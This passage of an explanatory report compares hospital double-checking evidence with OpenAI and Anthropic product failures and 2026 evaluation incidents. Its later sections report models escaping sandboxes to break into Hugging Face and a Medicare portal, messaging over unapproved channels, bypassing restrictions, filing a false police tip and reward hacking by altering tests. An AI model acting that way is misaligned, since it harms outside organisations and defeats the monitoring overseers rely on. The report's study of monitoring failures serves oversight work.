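There is little direct evidence on how much this matters in practice. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. A simulation can confirm that an argument is consistent, but its results depend on the modeller's assumptions. Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, added other ways extra guards could do harm, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. There was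 some evidence of such effects at US nuclear plants, partly from interviews with guards. But Bunn pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that these arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

### Double-checking medicines

The best data on whether duplicate checks work comes from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them.

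*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Only three of the studies were of good quality, and two of those tested the effect on errors. In one, observers in a Finnish hospital watched nurses give 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were less than half as high when the nurses double-checked. In the other, researchers planted errors in an experiment with 43 pairs of nurses and a simulated patient. A third of the double-checking pairs caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% in the single-check group. Two nurses working independently, each catching 9% of wrong doses, would together catch about 17%. The double-checking pairs seem to have done better, but only nine pairs across both groups caught the wrong dose, and the groups handled different drugs.

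The largest trial compared checks by one nurse with checks by two over about 129,000 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the trial found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, and that the trial's authors doubted whether so small a difference mattered clinically. At those rates, a hospital would need nearly 1,200 double checks to prevent one error. The true benefit could be larger, because the trial relied partly on voluntary reports and must have missed many errors.

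A later study at a children's hospital in Sydney helps explain the mixed results. Observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses and prohibited the two nurses from sharing details that might influence the result. The nurses checked independently for only 36 of these doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, the first nurse gave the second some of the answer, for example by naming the drug. For the rest, the check was incomplete or never took place.

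The required checks made no measurable difference. Observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a completed check and 71 without, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. We would expect this result from Sagan's first mechanism, since a nurse who hears what to expect tends to repeat the first nurse's mistake. But so few nurses checked independently that we can't tell from the study whether independent checks would have worked better.

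When a check was optional, nurses requested one about a quarter of the time. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the unchecked doses. Less experienced nurses were more likely to request a check. The error rate may have been lower for checked doses because people check more attentively when they have a real doubt, or because careful nurses both request more checks and make fewer mistakes. The researchers adjusted for differences in the nurses, patients and circumstances, but did not measure carefulness.

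Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which came to about 133 hours a day across the hospital that nurses could have spent on other work. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, time pressure, the lack of a free colleague or a belief that the risk was low. The review also notes that two checkers may each leave the responsibility to the other, as Sagan feared. It recommends reserving double checks for higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and working conditions to do them independently.

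The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which campaigns against medication errors, takes a similar position in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It acknowledges that good studies are scarce but defends selective, independent checks. That is reasonable, because the failure of rushed, dependent checks is weak evidence against careful ones. But at one hospital where written policy required independent checks, staff did them independently in 1% of cases, so defenders of these checks also need to explain how busy staff will carry them out.

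### From wards to AI teams

These studies show that people hand over information more completely when they have a structure and some training, and that a second check can achieve nothing when the first checker supplies the answer. It is less certain that better handoffs reduce harm, and the effect seems to vary with what else the receiving team can see. None of the studies compared an organisation that separates building, checking and running models with one that combines them.

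The two doctors in a hospital handoff have similar training, and the incoming doctor is clearly responsible for the patient. I-PASS mainly improves the incoming doctor's access to information. An evaluator and a product engineer at an AI company have different skills, and possibly neither is responsible for a particular check, so even a perfect summary could leave it undone. A patient who is getting worse also tends to show it within hours, while a faulty model can keep producing plausible output for months.

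Two parts of I-PASS should still transfer fairly well. Reading back would let a validator discover that the product team plans to give a model tools it hasn't been tested with. A contingency plan would prompt the builder to say what could go wrong later. In the invented case of the weekly feed, one line saying to recalculate the 10% threshold if the data stopped being monthly would have been enough, provided the builder had recognized "monthly" as an assumption.

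The Vista study is closer to the situation of AI companies, which also have many teams writing large amounts of code. It supports the modest conclusion that files or safeguards edited by many divisions deserve extra testing, whether the division of work caused the faults or was only correlated with them.

The evidence on double-checking probably transfers best, because the problem of shared assumptions isn't specific to medicine. Two evaluation teams that use the same test set, or start from the builder's list of risks, are much like the second nurse who has already heard the name of the drug. If both teams use copies of one AI model as reviewers, they may be even more likely to miss the same faults. A company can measure this overlap by testing both teams on the same set of known faults and comparing which ones each team misses.

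AI companies will find it hard to produce evidence as good as the hospitals'. A study needs roughly 1,350 handoffs before a change and 1,350 after it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad handoffs from 10% to 7%, which is about the size of the fall in the adult intensive care units. A large hospital can collect that many in weeks, but a company that hands over 12 major models a year would need 225 years. The company could collect enough much sooner by also counting smaller handoffs, such as changes to a model's settings, instructions or tools.

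Planting faults, as the researchers did in the experiment with pairs of nurses, would be quicker. A company could put a wrong unit in a data feed on a test system, or leave a permission out of a model's documents, and record which team noticed and how long it took. It would then know how many faults there were to find, which it can never learn from accident reports. The main limitation is that staff can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of.

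## When an AI product changes outside what was checked: OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a series of changes that made popular products worse. The companies' tests did not stop any of these changes, and both companies later published postmortems. Most of the changes did not alter the trained model, which is only one part of what a customer uses.

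### What users meet besides the model

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. It may also add memory, which is details saved from the user's earlier conversations. The company sets defaults, such as how much the model reasons before it answers, and most people don't change them. A router then picks the model or group of servers to handle the request, and the servers run the model on a particular kind of chip. Engineers can change any of these without retraining the model.

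Routing can change without anyone deciding to change it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, and switched to smaller versions once a user reached a usage limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company kept training the router on live signals, such as when users switched models themselves. Tests of the models on launch day would therefore not fully cover the product a month later. The PRA had the same concern about bank models that recalibrate themselves.

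Routing can also mislead outside testers. In 2026 Anthropic screened each request to Claude Fable 5 for subjects such as cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry. A tester who overlooked that entry could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

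### OpenAI, April 2025: the flattering update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff develop many small adjustments to the training, test each one separately, then combine them into a single model and test that. During reinforcement learning, several scoring rules called reward signals rate the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

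The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

Suppose the scoring rules give an honest answer 5 points more than a flattering one, and three changes each cut that lead by 2 points. The honest answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes. After all three, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

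OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

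Before the launch, OpenAI checked the combined model in four ways. Standard question sets covered personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked with the model to judge its behaviour, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured how they responded. Results on the question sets generally looked good and the users liked the model, but some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

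None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The A/B test was also a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up data, which it had also used in training the update. If users reward flattery, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model.

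*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. According to one member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, the team had said the new version felt off. Three employees recalled that the team had created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version. Four employees said that users in the A/B test had preferred it and were more likely to come back to it daily.

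OpenAI's account is milder. It wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The two accounts don't fit together well, though the testers could have been vaguer in their formal feedback than in the channel. In both accounts, people whose job was to judge the model's manner expressed doubts, and OpenAI went ahead after weighing those doubts against the A/B test. The company later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in his blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, also thought the biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B tests ahead of the testers' vibe checks.

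Restoring the earlier version didn't fully solve the problem. That version dated from late March, and Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI also knew little about how ChatGPT was affecting vulnerable people. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. In March, Altman had received many strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, and he had asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases can't show how much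 the chatbot's flattery contributed, or how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

### Anthropic, August to September 2025: three faults in the servers

In August 2025, customers began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published the following month, attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models.

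The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unexpectedly misrouted more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too, so some customers had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

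On 25 August a separate error in the settings of some servers made Claude more likely to produce text that would normally be improbable. It could put a Thai word in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic soon reversed an update for Claude Opus 4.1 and announced this in a status notice that Willison quoted. Sonnet 4 continued to produce stray characters until 2 September.

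The third fault had a longer history. A model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, then picking at random from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that on Google's TPU chips the system occasionally dropped the most likely token. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 40.01% and 40.09%, for instance, become identical in the 16-bit format but stay different in the 32-bit one, so the steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

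On 26 August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper repair and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests a chip was handling together, which operations ran before it, and even whether the engineers had debugging tools on. They reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug.

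Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the system by hand, and releases to a small group first. These checks failed partly because the average effect was small. On a hypothetical 500-question test where the model usually gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. If 16% of requests reached the wrong servers, and those servers answered 70% correctly, the score would fall by 1.6 points. With 0.8% of requests affected, it would fall by less than a tenth of a point. A test that bypassed the live router would show no fall. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final result could miss it.

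Engineers mostly couldn't see the bad answers customers were getting, because Anthropic's privacy controls limit when staff may read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. Removing the controls would make debugging easier, but customers would lose a lot of privacy. Automated tests can avoid some of this conflict, because checking for unexpected characters doesn't require anyone to read a customer's conversation. Anthropic has since added tests of that kind to its deployment process.

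Customers' reports led Anthropic to investigate, but it took most of August. Early complaints looked like the ones any popular product gets. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

### Anthropic, March to April 2026: Claude Code

Customers complained again the following spring, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, attributes the decline in quality to three more changes, all in the product built around the models. The API, through which other software reaches the models, was unaffected.

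On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the screen appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default.

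On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 of her Claude Code session files. According to VentureBeat, she concluded that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that the team had evaluated the change carefully and that medium effort was "a sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April.

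Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Cherny pointed out that a separate display change had removed the model's reasoning from stored transcripts, which probably affected her measurements. Her analysis was therefore better evidence of a problem than of its cause.

**Deleted reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the tool cleared it again at every later turn, leaving the model with only its latest block of reasoning. The model became forgetful and repetitive, and users ran through their allowances faster because the servers had to reprocess text they would normally have stored.

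Anthropic traced the bug to the point where Claude Code's handling of past messages, the API and the model's extended reasoning met. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts, tests of the whole product, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

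Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in its final answer, unless the answer needed more detail. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with the new model on 16 April. The line also applied to two older models that weren't as wordy.

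While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls this a 3% drop in quality, but a single evaluation isn't enough to support such a general claim. The effect on customers' work might have been larger or smaller.

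Some customers suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company admitted its infrastructure was under strain but has denied deliberately degrading its models. The suspicion is somewhat plausible for the effort setting, which openly traded quality for speed and lower usage. It is much less plausible for the bug that deleted reasoning, because that bug made the servers do more work.

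### Which failures were blind spots?

The test of duty, access and skill gives different answers for different failures, some of them tentative.

| Failure | Who was positioned to notice it? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | The Model Behavior team, which noticed | Overruled warning |
| Distress among ChatGPT users | Nobody: no team searched conversations for it | Unassigned check |
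| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Nobody at first: tests did not run continuously on the live system | Post-approval change |
| Stray characters | Probably the engineers who changed the settings | Missed signal |
| Lost tokens | Nobody: the old workaround hid the deeper bug | Combined effect |
| Less reasoning by default | The Claude Code team, which knew about the trade-off | Overruled warning |
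| Deleted reasoning | Probably nobody: the bug depended on three systems | Combined effect |
| Word limit | Probably the staff who tested the prompt | Missed signal |

GPT-4o's flattery came from a combination of changes, but OpenAI tested the combined model and its own experts had doubts, so the combined effect was not a blind spot. Those experts lacked influence, which bank supervisors include in effective challenge. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch, so a vague worry about the model's personality was even less likely to stop one.

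The routing error began as a blind spot but probably became a missed signal on 29 August. Anthropic then had a sudden rise in complaints and a record of a traffic change on the same day. Someone comparing the two could have suspected a connection, although complaints about the other two faults were also arriving that week.

The lower effort setting was a deliberate choice, like JPMorgan's decision to approve a model that ran on manual spreadsheets. The warnings came from customers, who could respond only by changing their own settings or leaving. According to Nolan, Anthropic's early communications implied that users were largely to blame for the poor results.

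The deleted reasoning is the hardest case to classify. It may have been a combined effect, but a simpler explanation is that nobody wrote a test that left a session idle for an hour and then continued it for several turns. A later experiment by Anthropic gives some support to the blind-spot reading. Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the faulty change along with the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic then decided to give its reviewer access to more code, which suggests that the original reviews had included too little.

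But Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra code, so it is unclear whether the code or the model's skill explains the result. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the faulty change, so customers could not have used it to catch the bug at the time.

None of these diagnoses proves that dividing the work caused the failure, because the postmortems rarely name teams. Anthropic mostly writes "we", and OpenAI refers to "expert testers" and "research workstreams". In the case of the word limit, the people who wrote the line imposing it may also have chosen its tests, and an independent validator might have insisted on a broader set. Or a separate evaluation team may already have had the broader tests but nobody told it about the new line, in which case the handoff was at fault. The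 published facts fit both explanations, which call for nearly opposite remedies.

The incidents are also skewed toward failures that customers could see, because both companies wrote these postmortems after days or weeks of public complaint. A change that made a model slightly worse at refusing dangerous requests might produce no complaints.

### Did the fixes hold?

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. OpenAI had also promised in its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer more ways to personalise ChatGPT.

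There is good evidence that OpenAI introduced the missing tests. On its sycophancy evaluation, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal during training, so GPT-5 may have partly learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. The figures from real users are more convincing than the fixed test, but they would have the same weakness if OpenAI used the same scorer to produce them.

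OpenAI took longer to address emotional reliance. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update produced 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards for people in distress. OpenAI created new evaluation sets for that launch, including one for emotional reliance, so its safety testing now drew on research that had been outside the launch checks in April.

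After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. The signal tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so its answers used the word about 78 times as often as the rest. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, partly because OpenAI reused model-written text in later training.

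Users and employees noticed the goblins, which no evaluation had detected. A test for sycophancy can't detect an unrelated habit, so even after the 2025 remedies, OpenAI depended on people to spot anything its tests didn't cover. OpenAI does seem to have given people's impressions more weight this time. When employees saw goblins in early tests of GPT-5.5, the company added an instruction to suppress them. But OpenAI didn't connect the habit with Nerdy until GPT-5.4, several months after the first complaints, and GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the cause.

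In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live systems and better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations. These measures may have helped in 2026, when the company could immediately confirm that the API and the servers running the models were sound. A year earlier, it had needed weeks to find the faults in those systems. But the three new problems were all in Claude Code itself, and once again neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced what customers reported.

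In April 2026, Anthropic announced remedies aimed at that gap. More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, which is a simple form of what banks call process verification, a check on the running model. Anthropic will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it will gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. Instructions meant for one model should no longer affect the others.

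Little outside evidence shows whether these measures worked. InfoQ reports that one user still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the word limit, but the wording the user quoted, "short and concise", is not the line Anthropic withdrew. A better test would be how often customers discover a decline before the company does.

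## Unwatched testing and training environments: the incidents of 2026

Customers complained about most of the product faults at OpenAI and Anthropic before the companies understood them. Internal tests have no customers, so if a model misbehaves during one, the people running the test may be the only ones who could find out, and in 2026 they sometimes took months to do so.

The most serious cases came from cybersecurity evaluations. Typically, the evaluator invents a company, hides data on its network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the model away from real systems. Evaluators also switch off the safeguards that would block hacking in a released model, to measure what the model can do without them. The sandbox is then the main protection, so someone has to check that the model can't reach real systems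 from inside it.

### A connection that neither company knew was open

Anthropic ran some of these tests with Irregular, a security company that builds test environments for AI developers. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but Irregular's test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says neither knew about the open connection until late July.

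Anthropic reviewed its test runs only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI models had escaped from a test. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed the access.

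The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agents Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling records for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had not yet begun its review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

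Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one test that used a company name its engineers had made up. They normally check that no real company or website uses the name, but this time they missed a little-known site that did. Irregular says the model received the internal addresses of its intended target and no instruction to go after the real site. Anthropic says none of its prompts limited where the model could look. Both statements can be true, since naming one target doesn't rule out others.

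The two accounts of how far the problem went are harder to reconcile. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its first three incidents. Irregular also says the name clash affected a few of its customers, so one supplier's mistake reached several AI companies.

Irregular gives practical reasons why it didn't notice the incidents. Customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and each assessment involves thousands of simulated attacks. Ordinary security monitors are little help, because they flag almost everything a model does when its task is to attack something. The incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. These reasons explain why trouble was hard to spot in the logs, but not why nobody tested the connection before the runs began.

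### Who could have noticed?

Irregular had the access and skill to test the connection, but it seems not to have understood that Anthropic expected the machines to be offline. An open connection would not in itself have looked wrong, because some of Irregular's tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Anthropic relied on the environment's configuration without verifying it. By the test of duty, access and skill, the check was unassigned. As in the level-crossing collision at Hixon, each of the two organisations had only half of the information needed to recognise the danger.

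It could arguably be called a missed signal instead. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In all four runs of one test, the model's written reasoning eventually identified its target as real, so anyone who read that far would have known something was wrong. But no one was required to read that far. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, and for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

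Random sampling often misses rare events. If reviewers had picked 1% of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 6%, and with a 10% sample it would have been about 47%. Once Anthropic assigned people to search all the runs, they found the first three incidents in about a day, which suggests that the incidents had gone unnoticed because nobody had been responsible for looking.

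In early April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". One likely reason is that the test machines held no customer data and had no access to sensitive internal systems, so a security team that ranks systems by what a thief could take from them would give those machines low priority. The danger here was that the tests could harm strangers on the internet.

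Setup mistakes also happened without an outside partner. When Anthropic checked the evaluations it had run itself, it found various incorrect sandbox settings that models had used, although none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. The partnership with Irregular added another problem, because one side held a false belief that the other had no reason to correct.

Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the sandbox before every evaluation, monitor runs as they happen and tell the model explicitly what is out of bounds. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. Both companies will therefore be checking the same setup, and each could come to rely on the other to do it. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible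 as long as a named person at Anthropic checks the setup.

### OpenAI: warnings that stopped short

OpenAI had no outside partner to misunderstand. It built the models, ran the tests and hosted the sandbox, yet in July 2026 its models got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had several warnings before the harm. Its technical report gives the dates:

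- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved channel to exchange messages with other agents. The team also saw agents using the internet when they shouldn't have been able to.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an evaluation and identified the message channel, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
- **5 July:** after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.
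- **17 July:** the day after Hugging Face announced a breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
- **19–20 July:** another alert led investigators to the agents' activity, and they connected it with the breach.

Responders had identified the message channel eight days before 5 July, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the response that day did not know about it or understand its significance. Similarly, Marshall's staff knew about the O-ring waivers but the senior managers who approved Challenger's launch did not, although that information had much further to travel than OpenAI's did.

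The decision of 27 June was a missed signal. The responders had a duty to investigate, could see the activity and had the skill to trace it to its source, but then misjudged how serious it was, perhaps because strange behaviour is normal in a hacking test. The May observation is harder to classify. If the team reported it and nobody acted, it was an overruled warning. If no rule identified unapproved messages between agents as worth reporting, nobody was responsible for connecting the May observation with the June alert, and the organisation also had a blind spot.

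The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

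The evaluations also lacked monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere. Before the incident, it used software to monitor models' written reasoning during many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards that block a model's actions from these evaluations because they would have spoiled the measurement, but it could have monitored the models without blocking anything.

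OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitors in place in early July would probably have done worse, because the company has since improved them with the incident in mind. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June someone answered an alert and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run or approve a restart.

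### Late discovery and late reporting

In two smaller incidents, the affected organisations also didn't find out for months. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days later, and said its review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patient records. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he had expressed his disappointment to the company. Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest there were delays in Canberra as well.

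In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was among the cases Anthropic found in its evaluations and internal use, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and says the company notified each agency and briefed the White House.

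| Case | Date of the event or first sign | Date of discovery or notice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic found it in August | About seven months |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | Anthropic found them by 24 July | Up to about three months |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Late May, when a team saw the first signs | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | Nearly eight weeks |
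| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September | 84 days |
| Police tip | July | Anthropic detected and reported it about two months later | About two months |

The gaps in the table end at different events. Anthropic's first two rows give the time until somebody noticed. The Medicare figure runs until OpenAI told the agency, so it includes any time the company spent investigating or deciding what to say. Closing a gap in detection takes monitoring or a wider search, but more monitoring won't help if a company already knows what happened and says nothing. That company needs a deadline for disclosure.

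OpenAI found other failures sooner, in a setting it was watching. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, it reported that its model for long tasks had bypassed restrictions during a trial with staff. OpenAI had limited and monitored the trial, so staff could see what the pre-deployment tests had missed and pause access.

OpenAI then added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. During some of those weeks, models in the cybersecurity evaluations ran without a comparable monitor, although OpenAI knew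 how to build one and had evidence that it was useful.

### Training tasks that outran their reviewers

Models can also go unwatched while companies are building them. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in thousands of training environments, each with a task, some tools and a way of scoring the result. A badly made environment may reward cheating. For example, a model that should repair a program might learn to earn full marks by altering the test. Developers call this reward hacking, and a model can carry the habit into other work.

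At Anthropic, environment owners build these tasks and other teams check their quality. The company noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat only late in training, and has since developed tools to detect reward hacking. The checks sometimes worked well. In February 2026, for example, staff saw that a model in training had begun addressing notes to a reviewer who didn't exist in its task, and they discarded three days of training to remove the habit.

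By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and flawed environments accumulated faster than people could fix or remove them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

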